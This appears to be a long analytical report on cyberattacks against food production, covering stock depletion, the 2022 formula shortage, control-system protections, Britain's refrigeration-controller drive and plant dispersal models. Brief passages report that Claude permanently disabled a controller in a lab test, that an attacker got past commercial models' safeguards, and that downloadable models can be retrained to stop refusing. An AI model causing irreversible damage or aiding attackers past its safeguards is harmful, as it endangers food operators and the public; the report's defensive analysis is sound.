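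In other respects, the model understates the disruption an attack could cause. It closes one site at a time, so it cannot represent an intrusion that stops a whole company or a fault in equipment that rival companies share. Schueller and colleagues also had no data on supporting materials, and they note that one packaging manufacturer might be critical to several large plants.

AI could plausibly broaden attacks by helping a small group deal with many victims at once or adapt its software to different equipment. But the attack on French refrigeration reached hundreds of businesses without any known use of AI.

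### When stocks run out

Suppose an industry makes 100 units of a food a day and customers buy all of them. An attack removes 20 units of daily output, and the remaining plants can add only 4, which leaves a gap of 16 units a day. The industry has 200 units in stock.

days covered = stocks ÷ daily gap = 200 ÷ 16 = 12.5

A five-day outage uses 80 of the 200 units in stock and causes no shortage. A 60-day outage creates a gap of 960 units. Stocks cover the first 200, and customers go without the other 760.

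A broader attack makes the stocks run out sooner. Suppose the attack removes 40 units a day instead of 20, and the remaining plants can again raise their output by 5%, which now adds only 3 units a day.

| Daily output lost | Daily gap | Days that stocks last | Unmet after 5 days | Unmet after 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 12.5 | 0 | 760 |
| 40 | 37 | 5.4 | 0 | 2,020 |

Doubling the lost output more than doubles the shortage after 60 days, because fewer plants are left to increase production and the same stocks have to cover a larger loss.

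Twelve five-day outages also add up to 60 days, but each uses only 80 units of stock. If the whole industry can raise its output by 5% after each attack, it replaces those units in 16 days. Outages a month apart would cost the companies a great deal, but customers would never run short. If each new attack came before stocks had recovered, however, stocks would shrink every time, and the series would start to resemble one long outage. More attacks across the food sector therefore threaten supply less than more attacks on producers of the same food.

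The example assumes that companies can reach their stocks, which Bakker Logistiek could not do during the Dutch cheese shortage of 2021. It also assumes that customers do not panic-buy. If they bought 10% more than usual, the daily gap in the original example would grow from 16 units to 26, and the stocks would last less than eight days.

Real outages have varied in length from days to many months.

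| Event | Cause | Length |
|---|---|---|
| JBS, 2021 | Ransomware | 4 days until all sites were running normally |
| Bakker Logistiek, 2021 | Ransomware | About a week |
| Fairlife, 2026 | Cyberattack | Most production back 11 days after disclosure |
| UNFI, 2025 | Cyberattack | Several weeks for critical online systems |
| Tyson's Kansas plant, 2019 | Fire | About 4 months |
| Abbott's Michigan formula plant, 2022 | Contamination, then a flood | 3½ months to the first restart, over 6 to full product range |
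| Strait of Hormuz, 2026 | War | More than 6 months |

The disruptions from the cyberattacks lasted days or weeks, while those from the fire, the contamination and the war lasted months. Companies can restore computers from backups, but they have to rebuild a burnt plant. These are only a few well-known cases, and an attack that destroyed machinery could take much longer to recover from than any of the cyberattacks listed.

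There is little evidence on whether AI would make outages longer. Cyber-range tests usually end when the model reaches its goal, so they do not measure how long a plant would need to recover. AI could lengthen outages if it let unskilled attackers damage equipment, even by accident, as Claude did when it permanently disabled a controller in Forescout's laboratory. AI could also shorten outages by helping companies find the damage and rebuild their systems, and it is not known which effect would be larger.

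### The American infant-formula shortage of 2022

In 2022 the closure of one factory left American parents short of infant formula for months. The case shows what happens when a large stoppage outlasts stocks and buyers struggle to find substitutes. It does not show how easily an attacker could stop a plant, because the cause was bacterial contamination.

Four companies made about 90% of American baby formula, according to Press Herald (2022). The largest was Abbott, the maker of Similac, which supplied 40% of the national total (*The Curious Case of Baby Formula in the United States in 2022*). Abbott's biggest formula plant was in Sturgis, Michigan, but the company declined to say how much of its formula was made there.

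A former employee had warned the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about the plant in September 2021. The allegations included falsified records and the release of untested formula. FDA inspectors arrived on 31 January 2022 and found serious problems with sanitation, the building and the equipment, according to a timeline in the National Academies' *Challenges in Supply, Market Competition, and Regulation of Infant Formula* (2024). Their samples contained *Cronobacter*, a bacterium that can kill young babies. Abbott recalled several products on 17 February and stopped production.

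Shelves emptied gradually. *The Curious Case of Baby Formula* reports that the national out-of-stock rate rose from 18% in January to 43% in early May and 70% in the week ending 21 May. NPR (2022) reported figures from another tracker, which showed about 90% of powdered formula in stock before the closure and nearly 70% in early July.

These figures are hard to compare because the trackers used different methods. The National Academies' chapter on the crisis, *2022 Infant Formula Shortage and Response* (2024), explains that out-of-stock rates also don't show whether a store had a suitable alternative. A rate of 70% therefore does not mean that 70% of babies went without formula.

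Parents understandably reacted to the shortage by buying more formula than usual in May, which made the shortage worse. In a survey of 178 families who used formula during the shortage, 20% had at least four weeks' supply at home. Some of these stockpiles were accidental. Manufacturers had switched to larger tubs to increase output, so some families had to buy more than they needed. Others tried several brands and kept the ones that upset their baby's stomach.

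Substitutes were scarce. Formula may be a young baby's only food, and some babies with metabolic disorders can use only a few special products. Sturgis made all of Abbott's metabolic formula. Healthy babies could usually change brands, but about half of American formula goes to families in WIC, a federal nutrition programme for people on low incomes, and each state's WIC agency normally pays for only one manufacturer's brand. States with Abbott contracts had earlier and more severe shortages, although the government began waiving the brand rules within days of the recall. Shortages also spread to states that had contracts with Abbott's rivals, partly because those rivals could earn more by sending formula to Abbott's states.

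Imports could not fill the gap quickly either, because American rules kept out nearly all foreign formula. The FDA relaxed those rules on 16 May, three months after the recall, and the government began flying formula in from abroad. Monthly imports rose from around 900 tonnes at the end of 2021 to a peak of around 3,000. Much of the increase came from Ireland, where Abbott already had an FDA-registered plant.

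The Sturgis plant reopened on 4 June, but a storm flooded it nine days later. Abbott (2022) restarted production on 1 July, beginning with EleCare, a specialty formula. Dairy Foods dates the restart of infant formula to late August, which probably refers to Similac. By September, in-stock rates were above 80%, according to Medical Xpress (2022). Dairy Foods still reported sparse shelves that autumn and suggested hoarding as a possible cause.

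The formula shortage would count as a systemic disruption if an attack had caused it, because the loss of supply spread well beyond Abbott and outlasted stocks. The National Academies concluded that the concentration of production mattered more than the concentration of sales, since other factories lacked the capacity to make the formula that families needed.

The plant stayed closed for so long because Abbott had to show that it could make safe formula again, which it could not do by restoring its computers from backups. None of the cyberattacks on food companies described here is known to have forced a plant to show that it could make safe food before reopening.

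Infant formula is also an extreme case. Few other foods are so strictly regulated or so hard for their customers to replace. A shopper who cannot find beef, for example, can buy chicken. Even so, most formula outages stay small. FDA's *Long-Term National Strategy to Increase the Resiliency of the U.S. Infant Formula* (2025) reports that later recalls, natural disasters and regulatory actions caused no meaningful shortages. The agency credits much of this to its own planning, which it has an obvious interest in doing, but those disruptions were also minor to begin with.

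AI has little effect on whether a baby can tolerate another brand of formula or whether a foreign factory meets American rules. But it could make substitutes scarcer if it helped attackers halt production at several formula companies at once.

### A worldwide loss of electricity

Some research on food catastrophes assumes a far larger failure than an attack on food companies. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) estimates how much crop yields would fall if electricity grids failed worldwide. It lists four possible causes: high-altitude nuclear explosions, a solar storm, an extreme pandemic, and coordinated cyberattacks on many grids.

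Their model covers maize, rice, soybeans and wheat, which together provide 57% of the calories people eat. It divides the world's farmland into small squares and compares yields in places that use different amounts of nitrogen, pesticides, irrigation and machinery, with allowances for climate and soil. The basic equation is:

ln(expected yield) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₚxₚ

Each x is a factor such as nitrogen use, and each β measures how strongly yields vary with it. The equation uses the logarithm of the yield, so removing an input lowers the yield by a percentage rather than a fixed number of tonnes. The researchers fitted the equation to data mostly from around 2005 to 2015, then reduced the inputs to what farmers might have after the grids failed.

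In the first year, farmers still have fuel for their machines but only about a tenth of their usual fertilizer and pesticides, and electric irrigation pumps do not work. From the second year, farmers also have no fuel, factory-made fertilizer or pesticides, and they use cattle to pull their ploughs.

| Crop | Fall in yield, first year | Fall in yield once stocks run out |
|---|---|---|
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
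| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |

Some heavily industrialised farming regions lose up to 75%. Moersdorf and colleagues think the real losses would probably be larger, because they lacked suitable data on factors such as seed supply and crop varieties. They also assume that enough transport survives to bring farmers supplies and distribute the harvest.

One weakness of the model is that it compares different places, and places that use more of an input also differ in other ways. It estimates, for example, that rice yields would rise by more than 10% without pesticides, which is unlikely to be a real effect of stopping them. The broad pattern, that the most industrialised farming suffers most, is more believable than the figure for any one crop.

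The study assumes that grids have failed everywhere and stay down for more than a year. It does not estimate how likely attackers are to cause this, and it describes past cyberattacks on power systems as relatively limited in scope. Even the destructive attack in Poland did not stop the wind and solar farms from generating electricity.

The percentages cannot be scaled down to fit a smaller attack either. If attackers stopped a large food processor, or even several, farmers would still have diesel, fertilizer and working pumps, and the next harvest would be much the same. If they blacked out one country for a week, other countries could still send it food and spare parts. The model leaves out such help because it assumes every country has lost power at once.

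## Which protections for control systems does the evidence support?

Experts largely agree on how to protect a food plant's control systems, but nobody appears to have run a controlled study of the main measures in working plants. The best evidence comes from a few attacks in which a protection visibly limited the damage. In one, separate temperature monitors saved the French blood service's stock. The measures can keep intruders out, stop them from harming machinery, confine the harm to one site or shorten the outage. None of them replaces lost food, which buyers would have to get from other plants or from stocks.

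### How the main measures work

**Taking controllers off the public internet.** If anyone on the internet can reach a refrigeration controller, only its own security features protect it, and those may be many years old. The owner can disconnect it or put it behind a private connection that checks who is logging in. Either step makes it harder for attackers to get in (the first of the five conditions for a systemic disruption). It also makes it harder to stop many sites together (the third), because an attacker can no longer reach hundreds of similar devices from one place. It does little against an intruder who is already in the company's office network. Full disconnection also stops alarms from reaching an engineer at home when a compressor fails at night.

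A dairy might **segment** its network by putting one firewall between its office computers and its bottling line, and another between the bottling line and the pasteuriser. Each firewall lets through only the traffic that the machinery needs, such as the day's production schedule. This makes an intrusion less likely to cause a physical stoppage (the second condition) or to spread to other sites. It could also prevent some precautionary shutdowns like the one at JBS, because a company that trusts its firewalls may be able to keep slaughtering while it cleans the office computers, though it would still need a way to print labels and take orders.

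**Control of suppliers' remote access.** One refrigeration contractor may look after hundreds of shops. If it is permanently connected to all of them, an intruder in the contractor's systems could reach every shop. Each shop can instead keep its connection closed and open it only for a specific repair, by a named engineer, for a limited time. This addresses the first and third conditions. But someone then has to be available to open the connection when a freezer breaks down at night.

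**Offline backups.** A plant needs copies of its controllers' programs and set points as well as its orders and stock lists. If the copies are disconnected from the network, an intruder cannot lock or alter them. Backups shorten the outage, which makes it less likely to meet the fourth condition, that a stoppage outlasts spare capacity and stocks. They cannot repair hardware. In Forescout's test, Claude permanently disabled a controller, and recovery would have required a spare controller as well as a copy of the program.

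**Independent physical safety limits.** A pressure relief valve opens when the pressure gets too high, and a thermal cut-out disconnects the power when equipment gets too hot, whatever the computer's instructions are. These devices address the second condition, although they often work by stopping the machine. A plant may still lose a day's production, but it avoids the months of repairs that a burst vessel could require.

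**Manual operation** can keep some food moving while the computers are down. For example, staff may be able to start a compressor from a wall switch or ship pallets from a printed list. This addresses the second and fourth conditions. Working manually is slower, as the wholesaler UNFI found, and some automated processes have no safe manual version. Staff also forget the manual procedures if they never practise them.

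**Rehearsing recovery** shows whether the backups work, who has the authority to stop a line, and which line should restart first. *Disruptive cyber attacks*, guidance from Britain's NCSC, covers recovery and preparation as well as prevention. Rehearsal addresses the fourth condition, and even a modest saving in time can prevent a shortage. In the earlier example, an attack left a gap of 16 units a day and the industry had 200 units in stock. A 20-day outage would leave customers 120 units short, but a 10-day outage would cause no shortage.

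### Cyber-informed engineering

Most of these measures are meant to keep intruders out or limit where they can go. In cyber-informed engineering, engineers start with a consequence to avoid, such as a warehouse full of thawed food, and design the process so that software alone cannot cause it. Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, began developing the approach in 2015, and the Department of Energy published a national strategy for it in 2022.

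Idaho National Laboratory (2024) lists the approach's twelve principles in a workbook for engineers. The first is consequence-focused design, in which engineers identify the functions their system must not lose. The second is engineered controls, which are changes to the equipment or process that remove or reduce the danger. Others include simplifying the design, checking what the system depends on, and planning how to keep operating after part of it fails.

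Ordinary security is still necessary alongside these principles, which Idaho National Laboratory's *Cyber-Informed Engineering Implementation Guide* presents as an addition to existing standards. The laboratory also has a more intensive method for companies whose services the US government considers critical to national security. This method, described in the laboratory's *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering* (2021), involves working out how an attacker would approach sabotage and then finding engineering changes to defeat that approach.

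For example, suppose a cold store wants to avoid losing a whole room of frozen peas. That loss happens only if the room warms up and nobody notices in time. The refrigeration controller can cause the warming, and if staff rely on the same controller for temperature readings, it can also hide the warming. In a test by the security company Claroty, researchers manipulated refrigeration equipment while the displayed temperature still looked normal, according to RWTA's *When the Temperature Says Everything is Fine…But It Isn’t*.

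The solution is an alarm with its own sensor, battery and way of calling someone. The room normally stays at −20°C, and the alarm goes off at −15°C. If the room warms by 1°C an hour and the peas are unsaleable above −5°C, the alarm goes off after five hours and staff have another ten to switch to manual control or move the peas to another room. If attackers heated the room, staff would have less time.

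The alarm helps only if someone responds to it. A stricter design would add a simple thermostat, wired directly to the compressor, that takes over when the room gets too warm. The alarm and the thermostat have to be separate from the main controller. If every cold store in a region used the same internet-based alarm service, that service would be a new shared dependency.

Physical limits such as mechanical relief valves are particularly useful against AI-assisted attackers because they have no software to attack, whereas firewalls and password systems may get weaker as AI gets better at finding flaws. An attacker with a more capable model would still need another way to cause the damage, and a well-designed process may not have one.

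Cyber-informed engineering comes from the energy industry. Industrial Cyber's *Harnessing power of CIE, CCE methodologies to build resilience* argues that other sectors can adapt it, which is plausible because food plants also have compressors, boilers and pumps. But no published study appears to compare food plants that use it with similar plants that don't. It is also cheaper to apply to a new plant than to one that is already running.

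### How strong is the evidence for each measure?

The best evidence would come from a controlled study that gave some plants a protection, withheld it from similar plants, and compared the results when both were attacked. Attacks that stop machinery are rare, so such a study would need a very large number of plants or a realistic simulation. Incident reviews describe real attacks, but a company whose backups worked is more likely to talk about them than one whose backups failed.

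Insurers could compare the claims of customers with and without a given measure. This would cover many more companies, but those that keep good backups are probably careful in other ways too. No insurer appears to have published such figures for food plants. Internet scans can show how many controllers are exposed, but not how much damage a measure prevents.

The table ranks the measures by the best kind of evidence for each, from strongest to weakest. A measure near the bottom could still be among the most effective.

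| Measure | Conditions addressed | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Independent alarms and physical limits | 2 | A laboratory test and an incident: separate monitors saved the French blood service's stock |
| Offline backups | 4 | An incident: JBS credited backups for its fast recovery |
| Manual operation | 2, 4 | Incidents: UNFI and American water utilities kept working by hand |
| Taking controllers off the public internet | 1, 3 | Scanning data on exposure, and expert consensus |
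| Segmentation | 2, 3 | Expert consensus, with indirect support from simulations |
| Control of suppliers' remote access | 1, 3 | Expert consensus only |
| Rehearsed recovery | 4 | Expert consensus only |

The evidence is thin even for the best-supported protections. Three blood service sites are a tiny sample, and Claroty's test shows why an alarm needs its own sensor but not how often alarms would save food. There is more evidence for alarms than for mechanical limits. A thermal cut-out might have prevented some of the 15 fires in France, depending on how they started. JBS's account of its backups comes from the company itself.

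The closest thing to a controlled comparison is AISI's test of Claude Opus 5 on two simulated office networks. The model usually succeeded when there were no basic defences, but never when they were present. But the networks also differed in other ways, and the defences included antivirus software, so the result cannot show how much segmentation would help a plant.

The attempt on the control systems in Monterrey failed, but that alone does not establish that network segmentation was the reason.

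Scanning data are also hard to interpret. In 2019, researchers at SafetyDetectives found 319 openly accessible refrigeration sites worldwide that used one British maker's equipment, after lowering their first estimate, according to News Made Clear's *Thousands of UK fridge controllers taken offline after security warning* (2026). In 2026, British companies took thousands of the same maker's controllers off the internet. The number of exposed devices may have grown, but the 2019 search counted sites, which can each have many controllers, and it may have missed a lot of them.

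The evidence for the remaining measures is almost entirely expert opinion, though the experts agree. Climate Control News' *warning to update controllers* reports that Claroty's researchers recommend prompt updates, segmentation and less exposure to the internet. Claroty sells industrial security, but government agencies, which have no products to sell, give similar advice. *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency still wants companies to improve their basic practices, and operators of critical infrastructure to invest much more.

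Expert agreement is a good reason to adopt all of these measures, but it doesn't show how much each one reduces the risk, so it is less useful to a plant manager who can afford only two this year. Cost is a sensible guide in that case. A separate temperature alarm is cheap and can be installed without stopping the plant, whereas segmenting an old network can take a long time and has to start with finding every connection.

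### Britain's drive to secure its refrigerators

In late October 2026, staff at Omega Solutions, a British refrigeration consultancy, found a serious flaw in controllers widely used in the UK. The security company Pen Test Partners confirmed the flaw, found further weaknesses and alerted the authorities. This led to a three-week effort to protect tens of thousands of refrigerators and freezers. The BBC revealed the effort on 20 November.

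Ingham (2026) reports in *Tens of thousands of UK fridges secured from hackers in secret drive* that the NCSC, the environment and food ministry (Defra) and the Food Standards Agency held conference calls with the industry and assigned teams to contact companies at risk. They warned dozens of companies. Owners then took thousands of controllers, each of which runs several refrigeration units, off the open internet. Some did this remotely, while at other sites staff unplugged the internet cables and checked temperatures by hand.

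*Britain Secretly Secured Tens of Thousands of Fridges From Hackers* (Faisal, 2026) reports that warnings went to restaurants, petrol stations, hotels, food processing plants and cold stores as well as supermarkets. Everyone involved kept quiet so that attackers would not learn of the flaw before owners had dealt with it, and the BBC held back its report for the same reason. This secrecy relies on the organisers knowing whom to call, and a small butcher who belongs to no trade association might have found out sooner from a public warning.

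Disconnecting a controller does not repair the flaw, although Reuters' *UK finds fix for fridge and freezer vulnerability after European hacks* (2026) describes the flaw as fixed. The manufacturer has issued its first updates, but News Made Clear notes that it is unclear how many controllers have received them or remain exposed. A shop that reconnects its controllers without the update, perhaps because staff are tired of checking temperatures at night, would be exposed again.

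The manufacturer also disputes how serious the flaw was, saying that an attack would have been harder than the researchers imply and that it has seen no malicious activity on its controllers. Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since the manufacturer has a reputation to protect and Pen Test Partners sells security testing. The government agencies evidently thought the risk serious enough to act.

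The cost of the drive to take devices offline does not appear to be public, but most of it was probably staff time. Most of the big supermarkets had to divert IT teams from other work, and a worker at one large chain told the BBC that they took hundreds of devices offline every day for a week. Checking temperatures by hand and losing remote alarms added to the cost.

The drive could be worth the money even if it wasn't certain to prevent an attack. The French foreign ministry estimated that the food spoiled in October was worth tens of millions of euros. If a similar attack would cost Britain £20 million and the drive cost £1 million, the drive would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of that attack by five percentage points. The £1 million figure is invented, but even a cost several times higher could be reasonable if an attack was likely.

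### Did the drive keep British losses small?

Britain's losses in the second wave of refrigeration attacks were small, but the drive probably did little to limit them. The attacks began on the night of 1 November, days after researchers found the British flaw, when most of the work had not yet been done.

There are better explanations. British businesses mostly use different controllers from those targeted in France. The three meat suppliers attacked in Britain used another make, which the drive did not cover, and their affected units happened to be empty.

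A London fruit and vegetable wholesaler noticed defrost lights coming on across his cold stores and pulled out the internet cable, according to BriefTea's *Hacked Fridges At London Wholesaler Showed 150C*. That would have cut off the hackers, but it depended on someone being there to see the lights.

There is a stronger case that the drive prevented later losses. By 22 November, no attack using the flaw had been confirmed at a British supermarket. But Faisal lists no new wave of refrigeration attacks anywhere after 2 November, so nobody can tell whether the drive stopped an attack or whether none was coming. If attackers had later hit unprotected shops in other countries while British shops escaped, that would be good evidence that the drive worked.

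The drive shows that an industry can disconnect thousands of controllers within about three weeks when the government coordinates the work. Disconnecting equipment is usually much quicker than upgrading it. The Swedish chain Coop had not managed to upgrade its equipment in the three weeks after the French attack.

### Can AI help defenders more than attackers?

AI can help overstretched security teams sort through thousands of alerts to find the few that need attention. It can also help them find equipment that nobody recorded, such as a temperature sensor that a maintenance team connected years ago, and notice when a device starts behaving oddly. The Food and Ag-ISAC, the industry's threat-sharing body, says AI gives defenders an advantage. The group gives no figures for how many intrusions AI has stopped, so this is expert opinion.

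Finding flaws is less certain to help defenders. Software makers and researchers disclosed roughly 48,000 flaws in 2025 and were on course for 66,000 in 2026, a 38% increase that the centre attributes to AI. Makers can write a fix for each flaw found, but attackers also learn where to look. Working attack code that used to take days to write can now take hours.

Food plants are badly placed to keep up with software updates. A processing line cannot stop mid-harvest for an update, and the maker of an old controller may never issue one. The Straits Times' *Supermarket fridge attack is just the start, says UK cybersecurity chief* (2026) reports that Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, warned that many firms have done "tech on the cheap". His agency expects AI to help hackers find old flaws at scale.

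When attackers can write attack code faster, a plant that updates its machinery once a year becomes only slightly more exposed. On average, a newly disclosed flaw would wait about 183 days for the next update. The plant is exposed for about 180 days if attackers need three days to write the code, and for nearly 183 if they need only hours. At an office that installs updates after four days, the same change would increase exposure from one day to almost four. The greater danger for the plant is that AI will produce working attacks on obscure equipment that nobody would previously have bothered to study.

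Attackers exploited only about 1% of the flaws disclosed in 2025, or roughly 480. The Food and Ag-ISAC therefore advises companies to fix the most dangerous flaws first and leave the rest for the next planned stoppage. Two free schemes can help them choose. One, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, is based on whether the equipment is publicly reachable, whether attackers already use the flaw and how much harm it could do. The other uses machine learning to estimate how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw.

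The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploit may not stay at 1%, because attack code that is easier to write could make more flaws worth exploiting. If it did, 66,000 disclosures would mean about 660 exploited flaws in 2026. Plants that cannot install an update in time can still disconnect or segment the vulnerable equipment, which also protects it against flaws that nobody has found yet.

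AI therefore favours defenders most where they can act quickly on the flaws it finds. A software company can send out a fix the same week it finds a flaw. A food company has to wait for the equipment maker, test the fix and stop the line, while an attacker can use the flaw without any of these delays.

### What can AI companies prevent?

AI companies can make their models less useful to attackers. They train models to refuse harmful requests, use automated filters to catch harmful requests the models don't refuse, and close the accounts of people who misuse the models. They can also reserve the strongest hacking abilities for approved customers. Anthropic, for example, released its September 2026 model in two versions with different levels of safeguards.

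These safeguards mainly address the first condition by making it harder to break in, and they could also limit how many victims a small group can handle at once. They are hard to design well because attackers and defenders often ask for the same thing. Forescout's researchers wanted a working attack on a controller so that they could study the danger, and a criminal might make an almost identical request. A model that refuses both requests hinders defenders, but one that helps anyone who claims to be a researcher does little to stop attackers.

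The attacker in the Monterrey case relied on commercial AI models, which shows that the models' safeguards can fail, but one case cannot show how often they work. Their successes are hard to count because an attacker who gives up after a refusal leaves no victim to investigate. No public study appears to measure how many attacks on control systems these safeguards have prevented.

Safeguards are much weaker on models that anyone can download, because users can retrain them to stop refusing harmful requests and the developer can't block misuse by closing accounts. If downloadable models stay four to seven months behind closed ones on hacking tasks, restricting a closed model delays wide access to its abilities by only that long, unless developers of downloadable models also restrict what they release.

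A delay of that length gives a software company time to fix many flaws, but it is less useful to a food plant with one maintenance stoppage a year, because it may end before the next stoppage. Developers of downloadable models can try to limit dangerous abilities before release, for instance by leaving some material out of the training data, but they cannot recall the copies afterwards.

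## Would more plants, suppliers and stocks make the food supply safer?

Spreading production over more plants makes a very large loss of food less likely, as long as the plants fail for separate reasons. It does not reduce the average loss, and it does little against a cyberattack that stops many plants through equipment they share. Spare capacity and stocks help whatever the cause of an outage, but somebody has to pay for them even in years without one.

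### Ma and Lusk's model of beef packing

After the plant closures of 2020, many people argued that a less concentrated meat industry would have coped better. Lusk and Ma built a model of American beef packing to test this claim. It starts with the 670 federally inspected plants of 2019, grouped into three sizes.

| Plant size | Number | Average cattle a year | Share of output | Processing cost, as a share of the retail price |
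|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 615 | 1,700 | 3.1% | 16% |
| Medium | 33 | 252,300 | 25.2% | 15% |
| Large | 22 | 1.1 million | 71.7% | 12% |

Each plant decides how many cattle to process, knowing that buying more raises the price of cattle and selling more lowers the price of beef. Economists call this Cournot competition. In the model it comes down to one equation:

plant's output = (wholesale beef price − cattle price − plant's processing cost) ÷ (α + β)

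Here α is how much the beef price falls when the industry sells one more unit, and β is how much the cattle price rises. A plant with lower costs has a wider margin, so it processes more cattle.

Ma and Lusk then invented two other industries, one with 22,000 small plants and the other with 30 large ones. All three produce about the same amount of beef when nothing goes wrong. To simulate a crisis, the model gives every plant the same chance of closing, set between 5% and 50%, and draws a random number for each plant to determine whether it closes. The plants that stay open cannot process more than before. The model then adds up the remaining output and calculates the new prices. It repeats this process 1,000 times.

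If each plant has a 30% chance of closing, each of the three industries loses about 30% of its output on average. The industries differ in how much the loss varies from one run to the next. With 22,000 plants, the loss is close to 30% every time. With 30 equal plants, a simple probability calculation gives about a 16% chance of losing no more than a fifth of output and an 8% chance of losing more than two-fifths.

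Whether dispersal helps therefore depends on how much beef the country needs. If it needs 60% of normal output, the dispersed industry is safer, because its output almost never falls below that level. If it needs 80%, the concentrated industry is safer, because it has some chance of producing that much and the dispersed industry has none. In most years the risk of closure is closer to 5% than to its 2020 level, and at 5% the dispersed industry does best at every level of loss that Ma and Lusk examined.

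At a 30% risk, the gap between the cattle price and the wholesale beef price grows by 179% in all three industries, from 16% of the normal retail price to about 44%. The actual gap grew by more than 250% in the spring of 2020.

### When plants fail together

The model assumes that one plant's closure makes no other closure more likely. For *n* plants of equal size, each with a chance *p* of closing, the typical spread of the loss around its average (the standard deviation) is then:

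spread = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

With *p* at 30%, this is 8.4 percentage points for 30 plants and 0.3 points for 22,000. But if the closures are correlated, the formula gains another term:

spread = √(p(1 − p) × (ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n))

The correlation between any two plants, ρ, is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. With a modest correlation of 0.2, the spread is 21.8 points for 30 plants and 20.5 for 22,000. The extra plants barely reduce the spread because the risk that the plants share does not shrink as their number grows.

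A shared dependency creates this kind of correlation. The next table compares four imaginary industries in which each plant has a 10% chance of stopping in a year, so the average loss is always 10%. Where plants share a make of controller, one fault in it stops them all.

| Industry | Chance of losing anything | Chance of losing half or more | Chance of losing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| One plant | 10% | 10% | 10% |
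| Ten plants that fail separately | 65% | 0.2% | 1 in 10 billion |
| Ten plants with the same controller | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Ten plants, five with each of two makes | 19% | 19% | 1% |

Ten plants that use the same controller are no safer from an attack on it than one big plant. Adding a second make of controller cuts the chance of losing all the plants to a tenth, but nearly doubles the chance of losing at least half. An owner who runs two makes also has to train staff and keep spare parts for both, so it is easier for different companies to use different makes than for one company to use several.

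The October 2026 attack on French refrigeration is the obvious real example, because the shops had many different owners.

Common ownership matters too. Four companies own most of the large plants, but Ma and Lusk treat every plant as a separate competitor because, they say, shutdown risks occur at the plant rather than the company. That is true of fires, but the ransomware attack on JBS occurred at the company level. Breaking up a company could therefore make its plants safer without adding new ones, if the new owners also separated the computer networks.

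### Do cities with more varied suppliers have fewer shortages?

The best-known evidence from real supply chains agrees with the model in which failures are independent. *Supply chain diversity buffers cities against food shocks* (Gomez, Mejia and colleagues, Nature, 2021) examined shipments of crops, live animals, animal feed and meat into 284 American metropolitan areas from 2012 to 2015, when severe droughts hit much of the country.

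They first measured how much each city's suppliers differed from the city itself in distance, climate, urbanisation, main products and position in the trade network. They sorted each city's supplies into 15 bins by the average of these differences, then calculated a diversity score:

D = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p₁₅ ln p₁₅) ÷ ln 15

Each p is the share of supplies in one bin. The score is 0 if everything comes from one bin and 1 if the supplies are spread evenly over all 15. A city that gets half its supplies from each of two bins scores 0.26.

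A city had a "shock" if its supply of one of the four products fell well below its four-year average. Supply fell by more than 15% in about one in four cases in the least diverse group, and in about one in 200 in the most diverse group. The second figure seems to rest on a single case, since that group had 202 observations. The curve that Gomez and colleagues fitted to all the data shows a smaller improvement, with the chance of such a shock falling from 25% at a diversity score of 0.2 to 5% at 0.8. Shocks to two or more products at once were also rarer in cities with more diverse suppliers.

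The pattern held when the researchers allowed for changes in demand. It also held when they used only the 69 metropolitan areas in the original freight data, leaving out the areas whose figures they had estimated. But this is a correlation over four years, and cities with varied suppliers may differ from the others in ways that the study did not measure. A drop in shipments also isn't necessarily a shortage. If a local slaughterhouse closes, fewer live animals arrive, but the shops may still have plenty of meat from elsewhere.

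The data do not support Gomez and colleagues' argument that their method works for any hazard. *We can now make cities naturally safe from supply chain shocks*, a Springer Nature Communities post about the study, includes the JBS attack among its examples of supply shocks. Drought is regional, so a distant supplier in a different climate is a good backup. But the score does not account for who owns the suppliers or what equipment they use, so a city could score highly even if all its suppliers relied on the same controller. Annual figures would also miss a stoppage of a week or two, which is how long most cyberattacks on food companies have lasted.

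### What dispersal costs

Big plants are cheaper to run, so an industry of small ones costs more in normal years. In Ma and Lusk's model, replacing the actual industry with one of only small plants lowers total economic welfare (the combined gains of shoppers, farmers and packers) by about 5% when the risk of closure is 5%, and by 8% when it is 30%.

Nearly all of that loss comes out of packers' profits. Shoppers and farmers do about equally well in all three industries, because Ma and Lusk set up all three to produce the same amount of beef. In a real industry of small plants, the higher costs would probably fall on shoppers, through higher beef prices, or on farmers, through lower cattle prices.

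Security also costs more per animal at small plants. If basic protection costs $20,000 a year at any site, a plant handling 1,700 cattle a year would pay about $12 per animal, and one handling 1.1 million would pay about 2 cents. Protecting the whole industry would cost $440 million a year with 22,000 plants and $600,000 with 30. A large plant has more to protect, but it could spend $1 million a year and still pay less than $1 per animal.

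The $20,000 figure is invented, but many small firms could not afford a security specialist. If their plants were more likely to stop as a result, the average loss would rise, and adding more plants would not reduce it. Twenty thousand plants that each have a 10% chance of stopping lose about twice as much food on average as 30 plants that each have a 5% chance. Small plants may attract fewer determined attackers, which would offset some of this loss. But most ransomware gangs do not choose their victims carefully, and AI could reduce the effort needed to attack small targets.

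### The case for breaking up the big packers

Supporters of dispersal take the same events as evidence that the industry is fragile. Hoptown Chronicle's *Meatpacking magazine explores how processor concentration affects beef industry’s resiliency* reports that meatpacking leaders and regulators saw the rapid recovery from the 2020 closures as proof of the industry's strength, while independent cattlemen thought the pandemic, the Kansas fire and the attack on JBS had exposed its flaws.

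The strongest reply to Ma and Lusk challenges their assumption that plants of every size are equally likely to close, which apparently did not hold in the pandemic. In *Measuring and Explaining State-Level Heterogeneity in Beef Packing Resilience*, Dhoubhadel, Azzam and Khanal (2025) describe their earlier survey of 289 plants, in which none of the smaller plants had closed and many had maintained or increased slaughter. Large plants put more workers in one building, so an infection could spread further.

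The newer study used monthly slaughter figures from 35 states. It forecast what each state would have slaughtered in 2020 without the pandemic, then measured how far and how fast slaughter fell and recovered. States that relied on plants handling more than a million cattle a year did worst. States that relied on medium plants, which handle 100,000 to a million, did best, and those that relied on small plants came in between.

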